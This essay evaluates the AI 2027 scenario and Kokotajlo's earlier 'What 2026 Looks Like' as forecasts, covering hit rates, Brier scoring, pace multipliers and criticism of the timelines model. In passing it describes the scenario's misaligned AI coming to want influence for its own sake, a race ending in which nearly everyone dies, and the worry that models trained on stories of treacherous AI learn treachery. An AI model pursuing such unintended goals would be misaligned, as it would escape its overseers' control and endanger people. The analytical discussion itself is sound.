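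Elections also depend on human choices and happen only once, yet Tetlock's forecasters gave useful probabilities for such events. The reply is more convincing about 2100, far beyond the few years over which Tetlock found forecasters accurate. Emissions are also harder to forecast because giving dangerous warming a high probability might persuade governments to prevent it. A forecaster can partly deal with this by giving a probability that assumes governments adopt no new climate policies.

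Schneider's prediction about what other people would do came true the same year, when the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper used the IPCC's scenarios, treated as equally likely, to calculate probabilities for future warming and published them in *Science*.

The later argument over RCP8.5, the highest-emission pathway, began because many researchers had treated it as the default. The pathway dates from 2011 and assumes that emissions roughly double by mid-century and coal use keeps growing. Its developers meant it as a high-end case for a world without climate policy, but many studies called it "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading, because the pathway required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Later that year Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5, partly because it had matched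 total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%.

That match is weak evidence for the same reason that Herrington's comparisons are. The pathways had not diverged much by 2020, so we can infer little about the rest of the century from a good fit up to then. Current energy outlooks differ greatly from RCP8.5. The business-as-usual scenarios described in Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) range from a rough plateau in emissions to a 29% fall by 2050.

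An engineer can still use RCP8.5 to check whether a sea wall would survive a very bad outcome, but it was a mistake to use it to estimate the damage people should expect. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, which was roughly the kind of judgment Schneider had asked for twenty years earlier.

### The forerunner of AI 2027

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. His stated goal was to make it as realistic as he could. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had made his best guess about each year and continued from there, but had never been confident that every detail would happen. He used much the same method for AI 2027.

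These are some of the clearer hits and misses:

| In the story | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue is high enough to recover training costs within a year or so | 2023 | Correct. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $2 billion by the end of 2023 |
| Developers focus on making models work longer before answering, not on making them bigger | 2025 | Broadly correct |
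| AI assistants become widely useful | 2026 | Correct |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | Too low. The number has passed a billion |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Happened in late 2022 |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as people | 2025 | Happened in late 2022, though the human players didn't know their opponent was an AI |
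| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong. The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate political camps | By 2026 | Mostly wrong |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the most systematic grading. The grader picked out 35 statements about 2022–2024 and judged 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell each year, from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 5 out of 10 for 2023 and 7 out of 16 for 2024. The grader thought the technical claims did better than the social ones, which fits the table. Kokotajlo foresaw much of what the technology would do but was wrong about how political groups would use it.

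The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. It was also hardly independent, since the grader changed several scores after showing a first version to Eli Lifland, who was soon to publish AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Lifland did not check everything or endorse all the scores.

The graders sometimes disagreed. Kokotajlo had written that 2024 would bring no models substantially bigger than those of the year before. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* lists this among his most impressive predictions. Collier counts it as a miss because developers trained some bigger models in 2024. Kokotajlo had not defined "substantially", so both verdicts are defensible. He told Collier that his claims about chip factories were also too imprecise to show exactly how wrong he had been.

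Scott Alexander gave the warmest praise, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before admitting several exceptions. Alexander had helped write AI 2027, so he had an interest in presenting its lead author as a good forecaster.

### Remembering the winners

People still discuss "What 2026 Looks Like" partly because it did well. Many other people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and hardly anyone goes back to grade the stories that failed. If fifty people had published detailed stories that year, each with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and readers would later have heard mainly about the successes.

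Many of the nineteen correct statements followed from a single view, that AI models would keep improving quickly as companies spent more on them. Anyone who held that view in 2021 would have got several of them right, so luck is a more plausible explanation than it would be for nineteen independent guesses. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned through the obvious next steps for the technology but had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

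The grader tried to account for easy predictions by rating the difficulty of each from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). This is a good idea, but the grader made the ratings in 2025, when it was hard to remember how strange a world full of chatbots had seemed four years earlier, or how ordinary it had seemed to the few people who followed the research closely.

One way to avoid the selection problem is to grade everything a forecaster publishes. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions each year and grades them all. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses for the editions from 2018 to 2024, a hit rate of 53%. Of the next ten predictions, only 2 were hits, 5 were partial hits and 3 were misses.

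Kokotajlo's 19 out of 35 is 54%, close to the State of AI Report's rate, but that doesn't show similar skill. The State of AI Report predicts only a year ahead, which should be easier, but it deliberately picks unlikely events. Neither figure means much unless we know how likely an informed person would have thought each prediction was at the time.

The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is still a reason to take his next one more seriously. When Collier asked how much it should count, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", because AI 2027 covers fewer years but much more technological change. AI 2027 will be a better test, because it became famous in 2025, before anyone could know whether most of it would come true.

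## Is AI 2027 a forecast, a planning scenario or both?

Anyone who grades AI 2027 first has to decide which of its sentences are claims. Kokotajlo mostly left that decision to the graders of his 2021 story. The AI Futures Project gave its readers more guidance, but it reads like a mix of a forecaster's guidance and a planner's.

### What the authors said at publication

In the introduction to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project calls the story its "best guess" and writes, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It found claims about the future often frustratingly vague, so it tried to be concrete and give numbers, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. Unlike Shell's planners, it also asked people who disagreed to do so publicly, so that everyone could work out years later who had been right.

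AI 2027 also states in its introduction that it is not a recommendation. In a footnote quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a forum exchange with the critic SE Gyges, the authors explain that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true. "We emphatically are not doing this," they write, and they say they hope the events do not happen.

Other passages sound more like Herman Kahn. AI 2027 describes its project as "an impossible task", like predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, and compares it to the US military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan. It says that writing the whole story made its authors notice questions they had not considered before. A note beside the events of October 2027 adds that they were not particularly attached to this scenario and had explored many other branches.

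These statements are compatible. A person can make an honest best guess about something very hard to predict and also learn from the exercise. But a defender of AI 2027 can use them to answer every error in two ways, so it matters how firmly the authors meant each part.

### How firmly they meant each part

AI 2027 expresses less confidence in its forecast as the story goes on. It calls the forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because that part largely extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and the old trends are no longer a good guide.

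The AI Futures Project also runs a four-hour game in which 8 to 14 people play the companies and governments. The game begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group starts there because it is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, the games differ widely. In some, governments do almost nothing and leave the leading company in charge. In others, China invades Taiwan, and a few end in world war.

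During 2027, AI in the story goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. AI 2027 describes this speed as roughly a median guess, but says it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so a change that takes a year in the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Its authors chose the starting year because they thought it was the most likely one, not because it was their median, so the two central claims about timing are different kinds of estimate.

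On the AXRP podcast, Lifland separated the main points, which the team thought most likely, from the details it knew to be improbable. He counted misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) among the main points. The story itself doesn't label the two, so readers can't easily tell a main point from an improbable detail.

The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely than the slowdown ending. Lifland said the team added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like, to reach a wider audience, and because it worried that a single ending would make it seem more confident than it was. The team tried to write a version in which people had much longer to make AI safe, but could not find one that seemed politically realistic. In the published slowdown ending, humanity gets lucky in several places.

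The slowdown ending is therefore a conditional forecast. AI 2027 presents it as the most likely way for humans to stay in control, starting from the same events. The two endings don't make AI 2027 a set of planning scenarios in the usual sense, because they share everything up to the autumn of 2027. Neither ending covers a ten-year stall in AI progress, which an official might also want to prepare for.

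### Where the year 2027 came from

The team began its first draft in January 2024. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2027, as it had been since late 2022, according to the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team kept it in 2027. Nearly everyone on the team still thought 2027 was the most likely year, or close to it.

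Lifland's own median was 2038 when the drafting began and 2031 at publication. He later told a critic that AI 2027 was at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which would mean he saw about a 20% chance of AI progressing at least that fast. This is consistent with calling 2027 the most likely year, but few readers would infer such a low probability from the title and an introduction that describes the scenario as a best guess. Lifland said that the title made people focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median.

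The dispute became public after the group released a new model with later dates in December 2025. Newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction of doom. The AI Futures Project complained that the Washington Post had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians, and that several papers, including the Guardian and the Independent, had compared it with a single run of the new model. These are the comparisons they could have made:

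| Estimate for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 |

The date from that single run is neither a forecast nor a planning scenario. The group had set every part of the model to Lifland's median estimate, and reporters mistook the result on its website for Kokotajlo's forecast. Such a run can give a different date from the median of many runs, because medians don't simply add up when some outcomes are very slow. For example, Lifland's medians for fully automated coding and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

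The complaint about method is fair, but the newspapers were right that the authors had come to expect AGI later. Every estimate in the table moved later, and Lifland's median moved by more than three years. The AI Futures Project admits that it had not shown the old medians or the new mode prominently. It added its note about them to AI 2027 only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

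The estimates have since moved back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down.

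If AGI arrives in 2027, many people will say that AI 2027 was right, but its authors' probabilities will score less well. Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was in 2028, so he gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. His Brier score on that question would be worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. If Lifland's figure was about 20%, his score would be 0.64. If AGI does not arrive by then, both will score better than 0.25, even though the scenario's title will look wrong.

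### The model behind the date

AI 2027 came with five research supplements. The one on timelines drew the most detailed criticism, from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. That supplement estimated when AI would be able to do all the programming at an AI company. One version of its model projected when METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, would be long enough for this. Lifland told AXRP that he had given about 45% probability to steady exponential growth in the time horizon, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth.

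In the faster case, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. Adding up all the doublings, however many there are, gives

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. Titotal objected to this property in particular. The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks ten working years long (20,000 hours) from two starting points, without any help from AI in AI research.

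| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting with an AI that can do only 15 nanoseconds of work should make the forecast date much later. It adds more than 13 years if the doubling time stays constant, but only eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The date depends mostly on that 10%, which the team chose by judgment and the original model treated as certain.

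Titotal also argued that the model's curves fitted METR's past results poorly and that the graphs made guesses look like measurements. Other curves fitted about as well, but their predictions for when superhuman coders would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

Lifland argued in defence on AXRP that the time horizon must eventually become infinite, because an AI that is better than the best humans at every task will succeed at tasks of any length. He also thinks the horizon gets easier to extend as it grows, because an AI that can do a hundred-year task already has most of the planning and error-correcting skills for a five-hundred-year one, while going from one minute to five may require many new skills. But he acknowledged that the right shape for the curve is very hard to know.

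Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of titotal's corrections and paid a $500 reward for them. They still thought a model based partly on judgment was better than no model, and Lifland thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

Titotal has the better argument about whether the model supports 2027. Even if the time horizon must eventually become infinite, when that happens depends on a number that nobody had measured. This does less damage to the scenario, because its date did not come from the model. Lifland said the team finished the timelines forecast fairly late and used it mainly to explain its reasoning. Readers who believed the date because of the graphs had a weaker reason than they thought, but the criticism doesn't affect those who believed it because Kokotajlo's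 earlier forecasts had been good.

### Fiction, advocacy or prophecy

The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described AI 2027 as "rigorously researched science fiction" that uses its authors' best guesses as plot points. Lifland told the column, "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging." But *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, in the newsletter Future Scouting, criticized the scenario as speculative fiction "dressed up as rigorous analysis".

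Inference Magazine's review of AI 2027 recommended reading it both as a scenario forecast and as speculative fiction. The reviewer agreed that very good coding agents were coming soon but thought a superhuman coder could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035. He also pointed out how much uncertainty a single story leaves out. The story has to use one duration for each step towards a superhuman coder, but Lifland's 80% range was two weeks to 18 months for one step and one month to four years for another.

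That is a good objection to the form. The label "fiction" is less useful, and critics should be wary of it. Fiction isn't scored for accuracy, so if AI 2027 is only fiction, its authors don't have to answer for wrong dates.

Some readers think AI 2027 is really advocacy. Its website offers a choice between a green slowdown ending, in which people survive, and a red race ending, in which nearly everyone dies. AI 2027 says it doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending, but it does recommend slowing down over racing.

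SE Gyges argued that whatever the authors intended, people "broadly received" AI 2027 as a recommendation, mostly about beating China. The contest with China drives the plot, and Scott Alexander had rewritten it to be entertaining. Another participant replied that American officials had already been treating new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade. The authors' footnote is about what they were trying to do, so it does not answer SE Gyges's objection about what readers took from the scenario.

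A related fear is that the story will help to cause what it describes. Officials who read that a race is coming may start to race. Companies also train AI models on huge amounts of text, and a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI might learn to act treacherously. AI Futures Project's *against misalignment as self fulfilling* accepts that this can happen, but usually only when the idea is very prominent in the training and the developers do little later training to correct it. It also argues that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" beside all the text ever written. This is persuasive for most stories but a little less so for a famous one, because people copy, summarize and argue about it, and models can learn from that too.

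AI 2027 could also help prevent the events it predicts. If a company reads about the scenario's February 2027 theft, improves its security and stops a real one, the prediction will be wrong but the scenario will have succeeded as a planning tool. The authors aimed for accuracy but said they hoped for outcomes like this.

### A recommendation in the same form

The same group has since written a scenario that it does not offer as a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*, is another long and detailed story about AI. This one is "a recommendation, not a prediction". The American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the authors think the plan plausible enough to aim for. They wrote that they had now tried "both forecasting and planning", which leaves little doubt about where they put AI 2027. (By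 planning they meant proposing a plan. Shell's planners didn't recommend their scenarios.)

Before AI 2040 came out, Lifland described AI 2027 on AXRP as "predictive" and the new scenario as "prescriptive". He agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that the slowdown ending of AI 2027 forecasts what governments will do but is partly wishful about whether people can make AI safe. AI 2040 would instead be wishful about governments and realistic about the technology.

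AI 2040 will not have been wrong if no government adopts its plan. It still includes a forecast, because in its story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted. That claim can be wrong, but it can be tested fairly only if governments do not act. AI 2027 and AI 2040 have a similar form, so readers cannot tell from that how to judge them.

### Three ways to choose a standard

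One option is to hold authors only to what they claim, since no one should have to defend a claim they never made. By this test, the main points of AI 2027 are forecasts. But authors can claim two things at once, as Kahn and Wiener did when they denied making predictions and then listed a hundred innovations as very likely. They can also clarify their claims after some of the results are known, as Lifland did when he explained which parts the team meant seriously. His account is helpful, but only what the team published in April 2025 should count.

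Another option is to ignore the disclaimers and look at the statements themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they had worked hard to fill the story with "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and many of its statements have a date and a number. Others could hardly turn out false, such as that by late 2026 AI "has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones". The table applies both tests to four of the story's claims.

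| Claim in AI 2027 | What the authors claimed for it | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion in 2026 | A forecast from the better-grounded period | From company accounts, after deciding which real company is OpenBrain |
| During 2027, AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to beating all humans at everything | Roughly a median guess, perhaps five times too fast or too slow | With tests of ability that people agree on in advance |
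| AI comes to want things like knowledge and influence for their own sake | One possibility, with perhaps a 10–20% chance | No reliable method exists yet |
| A short slowdown leaves humans in control | The likeliest way to a good outcome, with some luck | Only if a company slows down at that point |

Even the revenue figure can't quite be scored as a forecast. AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, so a generous grader can pick whichever leading company comes closest to $35 billion. The figure is also a point forecast with no probability attached, like the EIA's oil prices.

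The remaining option is to classify AI 2027 by how readers use it. People who play the group's game use it as a planning scenario, so it does not matter to them whether China really steals anything in February. Students who leave university because they expect AGI in 2027 use it as a forecast, and they need to know that both authors who published a median thought AGI would probably come later. This test shows who could be hurt by a mistake, but it is a poor way to decide what the authors got wrong, since they cannot control every reader. They could have foreseen, however, that a year in the title would lead people to rely on that date.

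The numbers for 2025 and 2026 count as forecasts under all three tests. The tests start to give different results around April 2027, where AI 2027 keeps the same assured tone even though its authors are no longer confident.

### Praise for hits, excuses for misses

An obvious complaint about this mixture is that supporters can praise AI 2027 as a forecast when it is right, then excuse its errors by calling it only a scenario.

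Some of that imbalance is justified, because a bold prediction that comes true should count for more than one that fails. Suppose a reader thinks that the authors are equally likely to be good forecasters or poor ones. Good forecasters get predictions this bold right 40% of the time, and poor ones 10%. (All these numbers are invented.) After a hit, the chance that the authors are good rises from 50% to

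(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80%

After a miss, it falls to

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

The hit raises the reader's estimate by 30 percentage points, while the miss lowers it by only 10. Misses still have to count, because three independent ones would bring the estimate down to about 23%. A supporter who credits the hits but ignores the misses will think better of the authors whatever happens, as Tetlock's experts did of themselves.

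AI 2027 has mostly been open to correction. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The team also published a grading, which found that progress on its numerical predictions was slower than in the story. The team would be harder to defend if it treated the arrival of AGI in 2027 as proof that the title was right, after explaining in early 2026 that 2027 was not its median when it published the story.

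The complaint is strongest for the events after April 2027. In its story, AI 2027 gives no probability that a committee will have to choose between racing and slowing down, or that a whistleblower will go to the *New York Times*. Admirers will remember that AI 2027 predicted these events if they happen, but without those probabilities nobody can say how much the authors' reputation should suffer if they don't.

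## How does AI 2027 score as a forecast?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027. Three months later it concluded that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario. This is a good record so far for a scenario that critics had called speculative fiction. But a measure of speed doesn't show how confident anyone should have been, so it isn't a score in Tetlock's sense.

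### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo explained their method when they graded the 2025 predictions in February 2026. The forecaster writes a detailed story about the future, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly on track or going in an entirely different direction. If they are roughly on track, the forecaster estimates a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast as the story. The forecaster then adjusts the pace of the rest of the story to match.

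OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. The increase therefore took about six months instead of two or three, a little under half the scenario's pace. Lifland later put the figure at 44% in a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts.

The team graded 15 numerical predictions, grouped them into categories and averaged the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average, and the team summarized it as about 65%. These are some of the individual results, including a few that the team judged without a number:

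| Subject | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's best models, mid-2026 | About six months behind | About seven months behind |
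| China consolidates its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the story began. AI 2027 predicted that it would rise by 13 percentage points, but it rose by 2.5 in that time.

The team converts a pace into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 ÷ 0.65, or about 49 months, and arrive in May 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team expected the transition from automated coding to superintelligence to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

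This assumes that the whole story moves at one speed. Measuring the pace of the trends behind the 2025 predictions doesn't show how fast AI will speed up its own development, or whether it will at all.

### One set of data, several paces

The 65% figure depends on how the team grouped its predictions. Counted individually, the 15 items had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

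For example, suppose that seven computing items are exactly on pace, and that four other categories contain two items each, all at 50%. The average of the 15 items is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15, or 73%. The average of the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, because they thought computing power mattered less than what AI could do with it. Their argument is reasonable, and they can't have chosen the lower figure to flatter themselves, but a grader with a different view of computing power could honestly report 75%.

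The score for the length of tasks that AI can complete also depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's measure of this length was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the team's published graph. The two results differ because the graph contained an error. A strict grader would use the graph, since that is what readers saw.

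The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software research at an AI company. The critic at Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, since everything in 2027 depends on it. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as quickly as expected, but that the team had overestimated its starting level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and would make it 1.6 times as fast a year later. It then learns that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.35. The speedup rose by 0.3, as predicted. But measured from the original estimate of 1.3, it rose by only 0.05, about 17% of the predicted increase.

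Kokotajlo's explanation shows that 17% is a misleading description of the speed. The forecast was still wrong, because a company benefits from the level of uplift, not from how fast it is rising. The AI Futures Project accepted in August that reality was behind schedule on this measure.

Opposite errors also cancel in an average of paces. If revenue grows at 1.3 times the predicted pace and valuations at 0.7 times, the average is 1, though both predictions were wrong. And an event that doesn't happen has no pace, so the missing Chinese consolidation doesn't lower the multiplier.

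### The August and November updates

The 70–90% figure comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026). They calculated that if AI progressed at 75% of the scenario's pace, an AI that could replace a company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027.

The rise from 65% probably reflects faster AI progress, but the team had also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out the prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget, for lack of data, and split uplift into two items. Some of these changes are sensible, since an old miss shouldn't count against the estimate of current speed forever, but a forecasting tournament would keep closed questions in the record.

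The team's biggest error in August concerned public attention to AI. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed to be much more on people's minds than a year earlier. Attention may well have risen, but resolution criteria are meant to prevent forecasters from changing the measure after seeing the result.

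The November update started from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the story reaches five months later.

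In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model Kokotajlo and his colleagues were using, which relied on his estimates, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score. AI 2027, written in 2025, would then be closer on this measure than the 2026 model.

The forecasters expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for AI that could replace researchers. They could not decide why the August model had been wrong.

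The evidence for the five-month figure is hard for outsiders to check. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and its report covers only one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, still found the estimate consistent with what the companies had been saying and with visible progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.)

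The figure also covers only one quantity, the AI-driven speed-up, so it doesn't replace the August grade of 70–90%. That quantity is closely related to uplift, which had the worst grade in February. Either AI's contribution to research grew extremely quickly in nine months, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

### Scoring AGI by the end of 2027

The central claim of AI 2027 is easy to phrase as the question of whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. A person's Brier score on that question is the squared gap between the probability they gave in April 2025 and the outcome.

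| Probability given | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.95² = 0.9025 |

The 20% is close to what at least two of the story's writers believed. The 95% represents a reader who saw the title and concluded that AGI in 2027 was almost certain. If AGI arrives in time, this reader will score far better than the writers despite knowing nothing they didn't.

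A forecast's expected penalty grows with the square of its distance from the true chance, so the 20% forecast should score better than the 95% forecast whenever the true chance is below their midpoint, 57.5%. The authors' probabilities in November ranged from 35% to 65%, which means they would disagree about which forecast will score better.

AI 2027 itself can't go in the table because the story gives no probability for AGI by the end of 2027. A pace multiplier can't replace that probability, because it doesn't measure confidence. If AGI arrives in early 2029, reality will have moved at roughly 70% of the story's speed, whether a forecaster was almost certain of AGI by the end of 2027 or gave it a 20% chance.

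### Which probabilities count

The authors published some probabilities, but mostly outside the story. In the launch announcement on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", much as Lifland later did. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one of AI 2027's research supplements, gave full probability distributions for the arrival date of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

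| Date | Forecaster | Event | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Alexander | AI moves as fast as in the story | About 20% |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI can replace a company's software engineers | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | The same | 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 |
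| November 2026 | All the update's authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Only the April 2025 rows can show how well the authors foresaw the following years. Someone who in November 2026 gives a 50% chance of AGI in 2027 has seen nineteen months of progress since the story came out. Replacing the earlier number with the later one would make the record look better just because time had passed.

The later forecasts should still be scored too. One way to credit an update while still counting the earlier forecast is to average the score over the months in which each forecast stood. Suppose a forecaster said 20% for the nineteen months from April 2025 to October 2026, then 50% for the remaining fourteen. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, the average is (19 × 0.64 + 14 × 0.25) ÷ 33, or about 0.47, which is better than the 0.64 for staying at 20% but worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% from the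 start. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the average is about 0.13.

Anyone scoring AI 2027 will need the original pages. Lifland changed the timelines supplement on May 7, 2025, about a month after publication, and lowered his probability of superhuman coders by 2027. The milestone has also changed from a superhuman coder to an AI that can replace a company's engineers, a somewhat easier standard.

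In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI development, but some authors had been assuming no such slowdown. If governments pause AI in 2027 and AGI doesn't arrive, the forecasts made from August 2026 onward will be impossible to score, but the April 2025 ones should still be scored as written.

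It is also too early to decide which of the April 2025 forecasts was best. That month, the team's model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown faults in the model. In August 2026 he was glad he had, because the later date looked more accurate. But by November he expected an AI even more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027.

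### Checks by outsiders

Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from many people and scores them, provides the kind of test that the pace multiplier can't. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of questions there in June 2025, and the site listed 16 of them in July 2026. They cover AI's abilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. When the questions close, we will know whether the events happened and how surprising they were. But the scores will measure the people who answered, not AI 2027. Scoring its authors the same way would require a probability they published for the same event.

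In March 2026, a similar market on the betting site Manifold, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave a 48% chance that AI would be able to do everything taught in a computer science degree and a 9% chance that China would nationalize AI research. Few people expected China to do this, so getting that prediction wrong lowers AI 2027's score less than getting it right would have raised it.

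Most other checks have counted correct predictions, and their results depend heavily on how they count. A tracker from May 2025 reported "100% accuracy". *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) objected in July that some of the predictions it counted were obvious. In the autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September, a delay of "weeks, not months". But April to August is about five months, so a one-month delay means progress at around 83% of the predicted pace. The verdict was also too generous about SWE-bench, where the best score at the end of the year was about 81%, still below the 85% predicted for mid-year.

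The most thorough of the trackers covers 53 predictions. Its creator, who does AI consulting work in Hamburg and has no connection to the AI 2027 team, uses AI agents to gather evidence every week and approves each change of status by hand. The *AI 2027 Tracker* post gave these totals in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
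| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The creator counts the first three groups as successes, which makes 27 out of 53, or 51%. Excluding the predictions that nobody can test yet raises the rate to 61%, and excluding the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%. The tracker uses the AI Futures Project's grading as one of its reference points, so it is less independent than it appears.

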